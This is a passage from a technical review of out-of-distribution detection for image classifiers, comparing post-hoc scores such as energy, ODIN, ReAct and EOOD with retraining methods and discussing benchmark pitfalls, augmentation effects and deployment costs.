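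The researchers recognise that evaluating directly on the test datasets is unsuitable for real applications. They therefore also tested GEN on SUN and Places, two collections of scenes, and report that it led the other post-hoc scores by about 1%. But Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that GEN had a lower AUROC than energy on both classifiers he tested. On BiT, the gap was 3.0 points on SUN and 2.4 points on Places. On ViT, it was less than a point on both datasets.

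### Energy

As the IsoMax+ example showed, softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so entropy and GEN cannot use it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

s(x) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −s(x), so a familiar input should have low energy. The score is a smooth version of the largest logit, which some detectors use on its own. It is related to the maximum probability by

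ln maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ zₖ − s(x)

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for familiar images, so the subtraction can cancel much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

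The researchers say that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. Training does tend to raise the score of in-distribution (ID) images. If gradient descent could change the logits of one training image directly, a small step of size η would change its score by about

η [p(y)(1 − p(y)) − Σ_{k≠y} pₖ²]

where y is the correct class. This is positive whenever p(y) is between 0.5 and 1, because the sum is at most (1 − p(y))². But cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. Two networks can therefore give every image the same probabilities and have the same loss, yet have very different energies, so a low loss does not make energy follow the density.

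On a CIFAR-10 network, replacing maximum probability with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On textures and house numbers, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell. In the ImageNet tests of Liu, Lochman and Zach, energy had an average AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 81.6% for maximum probability. The extra information in the logits can therefore improve or worsen detection, depending on the network.

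### Temperature scaling and ODIN

In detection, the temperature T can be much larger than in calibration, because only the ranking of the inputs matters. At a very high temperature, the probabilities are nearly uniform:

pₖ ≈ (1/K)(1 + (zₖ − z̄)/T)

Here z̄ is the mean logit. Maximum probability then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the mean. The corresponding approximation for entropy is

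H(p) ≈ ln K − Var(z)/(2T²)

so entropy ranks inputs by the variance of their logits.

Suppose a ten-class network gives image A logits of 10, 8 and eight zeros, and image B a logit of 6 and nine zeros. At a softmax temperature of T = 1, the maximum probability is 0.88 for A and 0.98 for B. At T = 1,000, it is 0.1008 for A and 0.1005 for B. A now looks more familiar than B because its largest logit is 8.2 above its mean logit, compared with 5.4 for B.

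Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a high temperature with a small change to the image. Their method, ODIN, first computes how each pixel affects the maximum probability S. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln S(x; T))

The network processes the altered image, and the maximum probability it outputs is the detection score. Altering the image tends to raise the score more for in-distribution (ID) images than for out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

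With T = 1,000, ODIN lowered FPR95 from about 34% to 4% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. For a CIFAR-100 network of the same type tested on resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 82% to 44%.

These results depended on access to the test distribution. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and chose the T and ε that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that which OOD images are used for tuning seems unimportant, but a developer would still need some OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for ε without OOD data. In the ImageNet tests of Liu, Lochman and Zach, ODIN's average AUROC was only 0.4 points above maximum probability's.

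### Nearest neighbours and activation clipping

Other post-hoc methods use the features of the last hidden layer. A nearest-neighbour score compares the features f(x) with those of every training image xᵢ:

s(x) = −minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖

Suppose the features of dogs form two separate clusters. An input halfway between them is close to the class average but far from every dog in the training set, so this score can flag it, while a score based on distance to the class average would not. The developer must keep the features of the training images to compute the score.

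ReAct clips activations before computing another score, replacing every feature value above a limit b with b. If b is 3, the features (0.5, 0.8, 12) become (0.5, 0.8, 3). The developer sets b from ID images, for example so that 99.9% of their feature values fall below it. The idea is that OOD inputs often produce a few very large values, so clipping lowers their logits more than those of ID inputs.

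The benefit of clipping depends strongly on the network. In Rakotoarivony's ImageNet tests, clipping lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 70.7% to 48.1% on BiT but raised it from 29.1% to 29.7% on ViT. ASH-S, a related method that removes some activations and rescales the others, had an FPR95 of 33.2% on BiT and 93.8% on ViT.

### EOOD

Yang and colleagues argue that scores designed around classification may not suit detection. Their method, EOOD, instead measures how information changes inside the network. An image classifier is a series of blocks, each with one or more layers. Each block outputs one feature map per channel, and each map records where in the image the network found a certain pattern.

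Let B(l) be the feature maps after block l. EOOD computes

f(x, l) = H(B(l−1) | B(l)) = H(B(l−1), B(l)) − H(B(l))

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty left about a block's input when its output is known. Yang and colleagues expect a block to lose a different amount of information about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Earlier blocks may also retain differences between the two kinds of image that the last layer has lost.

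Feature maps contain continuous values whose distribution is unknown, so EOOD estimates the entropy from distances between nearest neighbours. As the formula is written, each channel's map is one sample. Estimators of this type have the form

H ≈ a + (d/N) Σᵢ ln rᵢ

where N is the number of samples, d is the number of values in each, and rᵢ is the distance from sample i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The constant a depends only on N, d and k. Widely spaced samples therefore have high entropy. To estimate the joint entropy, EOOD concatenates the maps from before and after the block. The paper does not explain how to match them when the two blocks have different numbers of channels.

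This estimate also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every value before and after the block raises the conditional entropy by d ln 2, where d is now the number of values in an input map. For an 8 × 8 map, that is 44 nats, even though the block loses no more information. EOOD may therefore partly detect how strongly an image activates the network.

#### Choosing the block

The developer chooses a block before deployment, using only ID training images:

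1. Cut each image xᵢ into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. The result, x̂ᵢ, serves as a pseudo-outlier, with familiar details in an unfamiliar arrangement.
2. For each block, compute the absolute difference Dᵢ = |f(xᵢ, l) − f(x̂ᵢ, l)| for every pair.
3. Divide the average difference by the largest one. This is the conditional entropy ratio, R(l).
4. Select the block with the highest ratio.

At deployment, a new image's detection score is its conditional entropy at the selected block, and a higher score marks the image as more familiar.

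The ratio is a questionable measure of separation because it doesn't reflect the size of the differences. If shuffling changes the conditional entropy of every image by exactly 0.01 nats, R is 1, the highest possible value, but the block is useless for detection if ID images differ from each other by several nats. Another block might change the entropy by between 5 and 10 nats, with an average of 7.5, while ID images differ by only 1 nat. This block would separate the two groups perfectly, but its ratio would be only 0.75. The absolute value also doesn't show whether shuffling raises or lowers the entropy, although the final rule depends on OOD images having lower values.

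In both cases where the researchers compared blocks, the ratio nevertheless selected the block that performed best on the real OOD datasets. This was the 10th of 12 blocks in a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 12th of 16 in a WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, shuffling 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 grids led to the same choice.

EOOD uses ID training images to choose the block, but it needs no labels, OOD images or weight updates. It requires access to the network's internal layers, so it doesn't work with a classifier that only returns probabilities. It also requires extra computation for each image, which the costs section covers.

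#### Results

Yang and colleagues compared EOOD with six other post-hoc methods. These include TFEM, which pulls extreme features back into a typical range, and LAPS, which extends TFEM by treating channels differently. The next table shows percentages averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| ID dataset and network | EOOD: AUROC | Best other AUROC | EOOD: FPR95 | Best other FPR95 |
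|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 94.8 | 91.6 (TFEM) | 23.7 | 46.3 (TFEM) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 95.9 | 94.1 (ReAct) | 21.8 | 28.1 (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 84.5 | 80.4 (LAPS) | 43.4 | 72.4 (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 87.4 | 84.0 (ODIN) | 45.7 | 58.9 (ODIN) |
| ImageNet-1K, VGG-16 | 77.3 | 81.5 (TFEM) | 57.7 | 55.4 (TFEM) |
| ImageNet-1K, WideResNet-50 | 82.9 | 81.1 (TFEM) | 59.8 | 63.9 (TFEM) |

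EOOD performs best on both measures for every CIFAR network. Two of the six CIFAR test sets are the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that OpenOOD dropped because of visible artefacts. Without these two sets, EOOD still has the lowest average FPR95 for all four networks.

On ImageNet-1K with VGG-16, EOOD's AUROC is below that of TFEM, LAPS, energy and ODIN. Its FPR95 is second only to TFEM's.

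The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, EOOD's FPR95 is 15.9% on house numbers, compared with 70.5% for the next-best method. On LSUN scenes, with the same network, its FPR95 is 78.9%, worse than the 72.5% of maximum probability.

The evidence on near-OOD images is weaker. For CIFAR, the researchers used only resized Tiny ImageNet as a near-OOD set, and they did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-O, their near-OOD set for ImageNet-1K, EOOD's FPR95 was lower than that of the other methods but still at least 83% for both networks, which means that EOOD accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

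Two of the improvements stated in the text do not match the tables. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the text gives a 51.95% reduction in FPR95 compared with the second-best method, but the table shows a fall from 72.44% to 43.40%, which is 29 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. For WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-100, the text gives a reduction of 11.57%, but the table implies 13 points, or 22%. The improvements stated for WideResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K match the table as relative changes.

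Yang and colleagues also say that avoiding retraining significantly reduces deployment time. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They compared EOOD only with other post-hoc methods, which also require no retraining, and they report no running times.

### Combining scores

Different scores respond to different signs of unfamiliarity, so a combination might miss fewer OOD inputs. Liu, Lochman and Zach multiplied GEN by the length of the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which ID features vary. On BiT, this raised the average AUROC from 80.0% to 91.6%. ViM, an earlier method that combines the same feature information with energy, reached 90.5% on BiT and did slightly better than the GEN combination on Swin. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the feature information, which requires ID training images to compute, rather than from the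 choice between entropy and energy.

Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) combines more signals, including ViM, a score based on the nearest class average, and SCALE, which rescales the features before computing energy. It increases the score when the class with the nearest average also has the largest logit. With ViT, this was true for 90% of ImageNet-1K images but only 43% of iNaturalist images and 66% of Places images.

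Compared with the best single method in his tests, MME lowered FPR95 from 33.2% to 27.6% on BiT and from 38.4% to 29.0% on a CIFAR-100 network. The reduction was only about one percentage point on ViT and on a CIFAR-10 network.

Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that multiplying scores separates ID and OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. However, the proof concerns the difference between the average ID and OOD scores, which is a weak guide to how well a detector ranks inputs. Suppose one score is always 3 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, so its AUROC is 100%. A second score is 1 or 3 with equal probability for both kinds of input. The product is 3 or 9 for ID inputs and 2 or 6 for OOD inputs. The difference between the averages doubles from 1 to 2, but AUROC falls to 75% because an ID input with a product of 3 ranks below an OOD input with a product of 6. The evidence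 for MME is therefore its measured results.

Another approach is to choose a score to suit the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes each trained classifier with eight numbers that measure how close its features are to neural collapse. A simple model uses these numbers to predict which detectors will be competitive, without any OOD images for the new classifier. The paper fits the model on one type of network, VGG-13, and applies it to another, ResNet-18.

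Each network's predicted shortlist was judged by how far its best detector fell behind the best detector overall. This shortfall was 55–80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector used on every network. But the comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best detector, which a developer without OOD images would not be able to identify.

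## Detection accuracy of retrained and fixed networks

The detection gains reported so far come from different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so comparing AUROCs across papers doesn't show whether retraining beats scoring a fixed network. Answering that question requires a test that changes only the training or only the score.

### What a comparison must hold equal

Both detectors should use the same architecture, because some scores work on one kind of network and fail on another. In Rakotoarivony's tests, ASH-S worked on BiT but failed on ViT, so outperforming it on ViT would have been very weak evidence for retraining.

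Both networks should also train on the same in-distribution (ID) images. Pretraining also matters, because a network that has already trained on the supposedly unknown classes has an advantage that does not come from the loss or the score.

Outlier data are harder to equalise because Outlier Exposure trains on photographs that most scores for a fixed network do not use. A comparison between them therefore measures the combined value of the photographs and retraining. At the very least, the training outliers must show different classes from the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the first version of OpenOOD the two shared classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

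Results can also depend on the images used for tuning. The original tests of ODIN used images from each test distribution for tuning. OpenOOD v1.5 instead sets aside validation images whose classes do not occur in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. These are 1,000 photographs from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR datasets and 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Methods with many settings still benefit a little, because the tests include other photographs from the same two collections, which are similar in style to the validation images even though their classes differ.

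Errors in the test sets limit the AUROC that any detector can reach. If 5% of the images labeled OOD show ID classes and look like ordinary ID images, even an ideal detector can do no better than chance on them, so its AUROC is at most 97.5%. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 before testing on CIFAR.

Retraining also adds random variation, because two training runs with the same loss produce different networks. A post-hoc score normally gives the same result every time on the same saved weights. In the experiments of Genç and colleagues, the standard deviation over five runs reached 1.4 points of AUROC, so a one-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of an improvement.

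### Outlier data beyond CIFAR

OpenOOD v1.5 provides training outliers for three of its four ID datasets. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the outliers are a set called ImageNet-800. Because both sets come from ImageNet, a network can't separate them by the style of the collection, which is how Bitterwolf and colleagues' network separated CIFAR from OpenImages.

The benchmark has no outlier set for ImageNet-1K, so it cannot show whether outlier training helps at that scale. This is probably because suitable outliers are hard to find. The 800 remaining classes are now ID classes, so they cannot serve as outliers. ImageNet-21K is the obvious next source, but the near-OOD test set SSB-hard takes its 980 classes from it. Another test set, OpenImage-O, comes from Open Images, which is also a large collection. Anyone training on either collection would first have to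 remove the test classes.

The benchmark also leaves the ImageNet training images unchanged, so researchers can test post-hoc methods directly on any existing ImageNet classifier. Testing a new loss still requires a full training run.

The earlier result closest to a large-scale test of outlier training comes from the Places365 network of Hendrycks and colleagues. Training with outliers greatly improved its detection of ImageNet photographs but hardly improved its detection of unfamiliar kinds of scene. The method can evidently still help at this scale, but not when new images resemble the ID classes. It may therefore help less on ImageNet-1K, where a new object is more likely to resemble one of the 1,000 varied classes.

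Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and combinations of them on ImageNet-1K and found that no method performed best on every dataset. A loss or score that performs best on CIFAR-10 therefore needs to be retested on any larger dataset.

### Four losses under one protocol

Genç and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with four losses on three OpenOOD datasets. Besides cross-entropy, they used:

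- prototype loss, which computes class probabilities from distances to learned class prototypes, as IsoMax does, and also pulls each image towards its own prototype
- triplet loss, which takes three images at a time and requires two of the same class to lie closer together than two of different classes, by a fixed margin
- average precision (AP) loss, which trains the network to rank the images of each class above all other images on that class's output.

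The table gives ID accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in that order, in percent and averaged over five runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| AP | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |
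| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |

On CIFAR-10, the best alternative loss beats cross-entropy by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.4 points on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy leads by 1.0 point on near-OOD images and nearly ties on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy leads by 1.1 points on near-OOD images and 0.6 points on far-OOD images. The small advantage of an alternative loss disappears as the dataset grows. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent choice.

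AUROC alone would make triplet loss look better than it is. On CIFAR-100, triplet loss has the highest far-OOD AUROC, but it misclassifies 81 more of every 1,000 ID images than cross-entropy does.

The detection score also depended on the loss. For cross-entropy, predictive entropy beat maximum probability on the validation images of all three datasets. AP loss also used entropy. Prototype loss used entropy on CIFAR-10 and maximum probability on the other two. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image. A cross-entropy network scored by nearest-neighbour distance might have matched the triplet network on CIFAR-10, but the experiment doesn't include that pairing. The researchers acknowledge that they are comparing pairs of losses and scores, so the results do not isolate the effect of training.

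Macêdo and colleagues reported large gains from IsoMax, which replaces ordinary logits with distances to prototypes. Here, a similar prototype loss has a lower near-OOD AUROC than cross-entropy on all three datasets. The two studies differ in several ways. The prototype network keeps its scale when it classifies new images, whereas IsoMax removes it, and the IsoMax figures are for house numbers and other OOD sets from older benchmarks. Still, distances to prototypes are not enough by themselves to improve detection.

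None of the four losses is designed to raise entropy, and Genç and colleagues exclude focal loss from their study. The comparison therefore shows how hard it is to outperform cross-entropy with other common losses, but not how cross-entropy compares with MaxEnt Loss or Outlier Exposure.

### Accuracy and detection in 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether a more accurate classifier is also a better detector, as many researchers have assumed. If so, ordinary improvements in training would also improve post-hoc detection. They used 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. They applied 21 post-hoc methods to each version and retuned the settings each time. The eight OOD sets range from SSB-hard to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

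Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and declined slightly beyond that. The rank correlation between classification accuracy and detection, which is 1 when the two orderings match and −1 when they are reversed, was 0.38 below that point, −0.08 above it and 0.04 over all networks.

The rising part is weaker evidence for an effect of accuracy on detection than it seems. Most of the networks there had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. This training lowers accuracy and also narrows the differences between logits, so it could harm detection directly.

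The next table gives percentages for some of the networks, averaged over all 21 methods and eight OOD sets. The network in the first row comes from the adversarial series but was trained with alterations of zero strength, which amounts to ordinary training.

| Training | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.90 | 88.90 | 42.27 |
| Adversarial, the least accurate version | 54.55 | 70.62 | 73.24 |
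| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

AutoAugment and AugMix alter single training images, for example by changing their colours. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area, whereas mixup blends the two images. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques.

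AutoAugment, AugMix and mixup differ by only 0.11 points in accuracy but by more than 5 points in AUROC, so detection depends on the kind of augmentation. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation helps detection, which is compatible with these results if the finding does not extend to every technique that mixes images.

### What accuracy contributes by itself

A simple identity shows how much accuracy can do. Let A be the ID accuracy. A random ID image is correctly classified with probability A, so

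AUROC = A · AUROC(correct) + (1 − A) · AUROC(incorrect)

where the two terms compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. For maximum probability, Krumpl and colleagues report averages of 90.7% and 67.7%. If both stayed the same while accuracy rose from 76.19% to 80.92%, AUROC would rise by 0.0473 × 23 = 1.1 points. A recipe that changes the logits can easily cancel so small a gain.

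Maximum probability benefits from accuracy because it confuses misclassified ID images with OOD ones. Other scores are much less prone to this. The corresponding figures are 89.1% and 84.0% for nearest-neighbour distance, and 89.67% and 89.66% for GRAM, which checks feature statistics at many layers. GRAM is no better than chance at identifying the network's misclassifications, so it must be detecting something else about OOD images.

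How well a post-hoc method works also depends on the network it is used with. In a statistical breakdown of the variation in AUROC, the type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the network alone for 10% and the method alone for 7%. The particular pairing of network and method accounted for another 21%. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which most methods do poorly, raised this last share to about a third.

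SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks and GRAM the second best. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed at or close to their best on the original ResNet-50, and were probably developed on networks of this kind. A paper that compares a new training method with post-hoc scores on a standard ResNet-50 therefore tests those scores under favourable conditions.

### Why smoothing and mixing can hurt

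Label smoothing gives each training image a finite ideal gap between its correct logit and the others. In the earlier example with ten classes, the gap is ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.25. Training lowers larger gaps on ID images to this value and raises smaller ones to it.

Suppose that under cross-entropy two dog photographs have gaps of 9 and 12, and a lorry has a gap of 7. A threshold of 8 separates the dogs from the lorry. If smoothing shrank every gap in the same proportion, the ranking would not change and detection would be just as good. But the loss constrains only the dogs' gaps. If those settle at 4.9 and 5.5 while the lorry's falls to 5, no threshold accepts both dogs and rejects the lorry.

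Mixup has a similar effect through its labels. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the ideal gap between those two logits is only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The network learns to give partial confidence for partial evidence, and training rarely pushes it to produce the very large logits that distinguish an ordinary photograph. CutMix may have a further drawback, because it trains the network to recognise a class from a fragment, and an OOD photograph can contain a fragment that resembles a known class.

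The measurements of Krumpl and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. From the original recipe through mixup and CutMix to TorchVision 2, the features of the last hidden layer become smaller and vary less. The share of values close to zero is more than a hundred times as large with TorchVision 2 as with the original recipe. The largest logits of ID and OOD images also overlap more and more. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

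| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

These experiments do not test label smoothing on its own, since it appears only in recipes that also change other things. The evidence against mixing images is more direct, but the results depend on how a developer uses the technique. RegMixup, which trains on mixed images in addition to the ordinary ones, had an average AUROC of 88.1%, 4 points above mixup.

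The new recipes harmed detection less with nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM than with output scores. Much of the information about OOD images must therefore still be in the features, but the output scores do not capture it. Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with strong regularisation. They saw the same pattern in a smaller test on vision transformers.

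### Training a network to know its own confidence

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied three methods for training a network to estimate its own confidence. ConfidNet trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and adds a second output that predicts confidence. The DeVries method mixes the true label into the network's prediction during training, giving the label more weight when the network's estimated confidence is low. Deep Gamblers adds an option to abstain, with an adjustable reward.

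They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, in all three ways on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They then compared 22 scores, including the learned confidence itself. One of their two measures is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. It combines how many inputs a system accepts with how many of those are errors, and lower is better. They count every OOD image as an error and leave out misclassified ID images. If OOD images make up a share π of the test, then

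AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

For example, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, an AUROC of 90% gives an AUGRC of 0.15 and an AUROC of 80% gives 0.175. π is fixed on any one test, so AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC.

Learned confidence, maximum probability and GEN were among the best scores for finding misclassified ID images. For OOD images, the scores that most consistently did best were energy and the largest logit on near-OOD sets, and scores based on feature geometry on far-OOD sets. This order was broadly the same for all three training methods. So even when a network was trained to detect its own errors, a post-hoc score on the same weights usually detected OOD images better than the learned confidence did.

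The training method still changed some of the results. Training with Deep Gamblers brought Mahalanobis distance into the leading group on far-OOD images. Networks whose features had similar geometry also ranked the 22 scores similarly. This similarity was associated with the training method rather than with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights had quite different geometry, and their leading scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions reconstruct an image's features.

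The same study's method for predicting good scores from this geometry did not work on every kind of network. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the method's. The best score is related to how a network was trained, but nobody can yet use this relationship to choose a score reliably for an arbitrary network.

### Adding a post-hoc score to a retrained network

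A developer can both retrain a network and apply a post-hoc score, because retraining changes the features and logits that the score uses. The title of Papadopoulos and colleagues' paper presupposes that developers should do both. Testing whether the gains add up requires experiments with all four combinations of old or new loss and old or new score.

The table uses the IsoMax results for images of house numbers to show the change in AUROC, in percentage points, from an ordinary network with maximum probability as the score.

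| Network and ID dataset | IsoMax only | Entropy score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | +8.0 | +0.3 | +10.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | +6.2 | +1.8 | +8.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +5.1 | +0.3 | +5.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | +12.6 | +1.4 | +14.0 |

Retraining with IsoMax and scoring with entropy together improve ResNet's detection by the sum of their separate gains, and improve DenseNet's by 1.7 points more than that sum on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 more on CIFAR-100. IsoMax spreads the probability over more classes, which gives the entropy score more information. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar result with Outlier Exposure, where a score matched to the training loss outperformed maximum probability.

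ReAct, which clips a network's activations, has a lower FPR95 on iNaturalist than the largest logit by 14 points on the original ResNet-50, 17 points with mixup and 12 points with CutMix. Both detectors are much less accurate with mixup and CutMix than on the original network. With the full TorchVision 2 recipe, ReAct's FPR95 is 11 points higher than the largest logit's. Clipping probably accounts for most of these differences, because ReAct normally passes its clipped features to the energy score, which is closely related to the largest logit.

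A loss designed for detection could interfere with clipping in the same way. ReAct relies on OOD inputs having unusually large feature values, but Objectosphere trains the network to give them small ones. If an outlier's largest feature is 0.5 and an ID image's is 12, clipping at 3 leaves the outlier unchanged and cuts the difference from 11.5 to 2.5. Clipping would do little harm if the limit were high enough to affect almost no ID images, but there would also be few large outlier features left for it to correct.

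A developer who retrains should compare the post-hoc scores again on the new network, because the score that worked best with the old weights may no longer be the best. Adding the gains reported in two separate papers can overestimate or underestimate the combined gain.

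## Costs of deployment and maintenance

A detector costs money to set up, to run on each input, and to update when the classes or the data change. If S is the set-up cost, c the cost per input, N the number of inputs, u the cost per update and U the number of updates, the total is

S + cN + uU

Retraining does most of its extra computation before deployment. Post-hoc methods, which leave the network fixed, usually need little computation beforehand, but for each image they add anywhere from almost nothing to several times the computation needed to classify it.

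### Setting up

Modifying the loss adds little computation to training. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a loss that needs a calculation for every pair of classes. With ResNet-18, this adds less than 1% to the computation on CIFAR-100 and about 9–10% on ImageNet-1K, which has a hundred times as many pairs. In both cases, training took almost the same time as with cross-entropy.

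For a developer who already has a classifier, most of the work of retraining is the training run itself. Macêdo and colleagues trained their IsoMax networks for 300 passes through the data. Fine-tuning in Outlier Exposure took ten passes, but each step also processes a batch of outliers, which doubles the computation if the two batches are the same size.

Checking outlier images for in-distribution (ID) classes also takes staff time. If a person can check 1,000 images an hour, the 50,000 that were enough for Outlier Exposure would take 50 hours.

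Tuning multiplies the compute needed for retraining, because trying five strengths for a loss term takes five training runs. With most post-hoc scores, the developer can run the network once, save its logits and features, and try any number of settings on the saved numbers. ODIN is an exception because each new image perturbation size requires running the network again.

Retraining changes the network's weights, so the classifier has to be tested again even if its accuracy stays the same. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of images if they misclassify different ones. A hospital that has learned where the old network fails would have to do the same for the new one.

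In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale must notify the agency again before marketing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 807.81). New weights from retraining a diagnostic classifier may well count as such a change. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorise a plan for future changes in advance, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. A manufacturer that expects to retrain regularly therefore has a reason to include the retraining and its tests in such a plan.

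Adding a post-hoc detector that withholds some diagnoses also changes the device, so the manufacturer must assess the change. But the classifier's answer to any given image stays the same, so the existing evidence about those answers remains useful.

### The cost of each input

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMBOOD* that research has largely neglected inference time. The available measurements come from different hardware and software, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

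*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) compares more than 20 scores on small networks. The researchers used the scores to search for the best orientation of each input, with up to 60 evaluations per input. The table gives each score's total search time relative to that of the energy score, and the combined memory for the digit classifier and the detector's stored data.

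| Score | Digits | Letters | Sketches | 3D shapes | Memory, digits (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 18.7 |
| GEN | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 18.7 |
| ReAct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 18.7 |
| ViM | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 18.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 21.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 229.7 |

Entropy and energy are both short formulas applied to the same logits, so the 10% difference in their running time on 3D shapes is probably measurement noise. The nearest-neighbour score, however, adds time on the fastest networks and makes the digit detector twelve times as large as the classifier alone.

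Storage becomes a bigger problem on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so storing them for 1.28 million training images at four bytes each takes 10.5 GB. Comparing a new image with all of them takes 2.6 billion multiplications, while running the network itself takes roughly 4 billion. Mahalanobis distance requires storing only 1,000 class averages and one covariance matrix, which take about 25 MB.

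A developer can avoid most of the overhead of nearest-neighbor scoring by storing features from fewer training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which introduced the score, reports an inference speed on ImageNet comparable to that of other methods and tests the effect of keeping only a sample of the training features. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports an overhead of less than 5% on a subset of ImageNet for a variant that compares an image only with training images of its predicted class.

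A score's running time can depend heavily on its implementation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis distance takes 31 ms per image on CIFAR-10 and 56 ms on CIFAR-100, while *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) calls its overhead negligible once the statistics have been computed. Part of the difference may arise because the original version, like ODIN, also alters each image before scoring it. *Overlap Index* also reports 0.22 ms for energy and 0.02 ms for maximum probability. Both are simple functions of the logits, so the tenfold difference cannot reflect the computation that the scores require.

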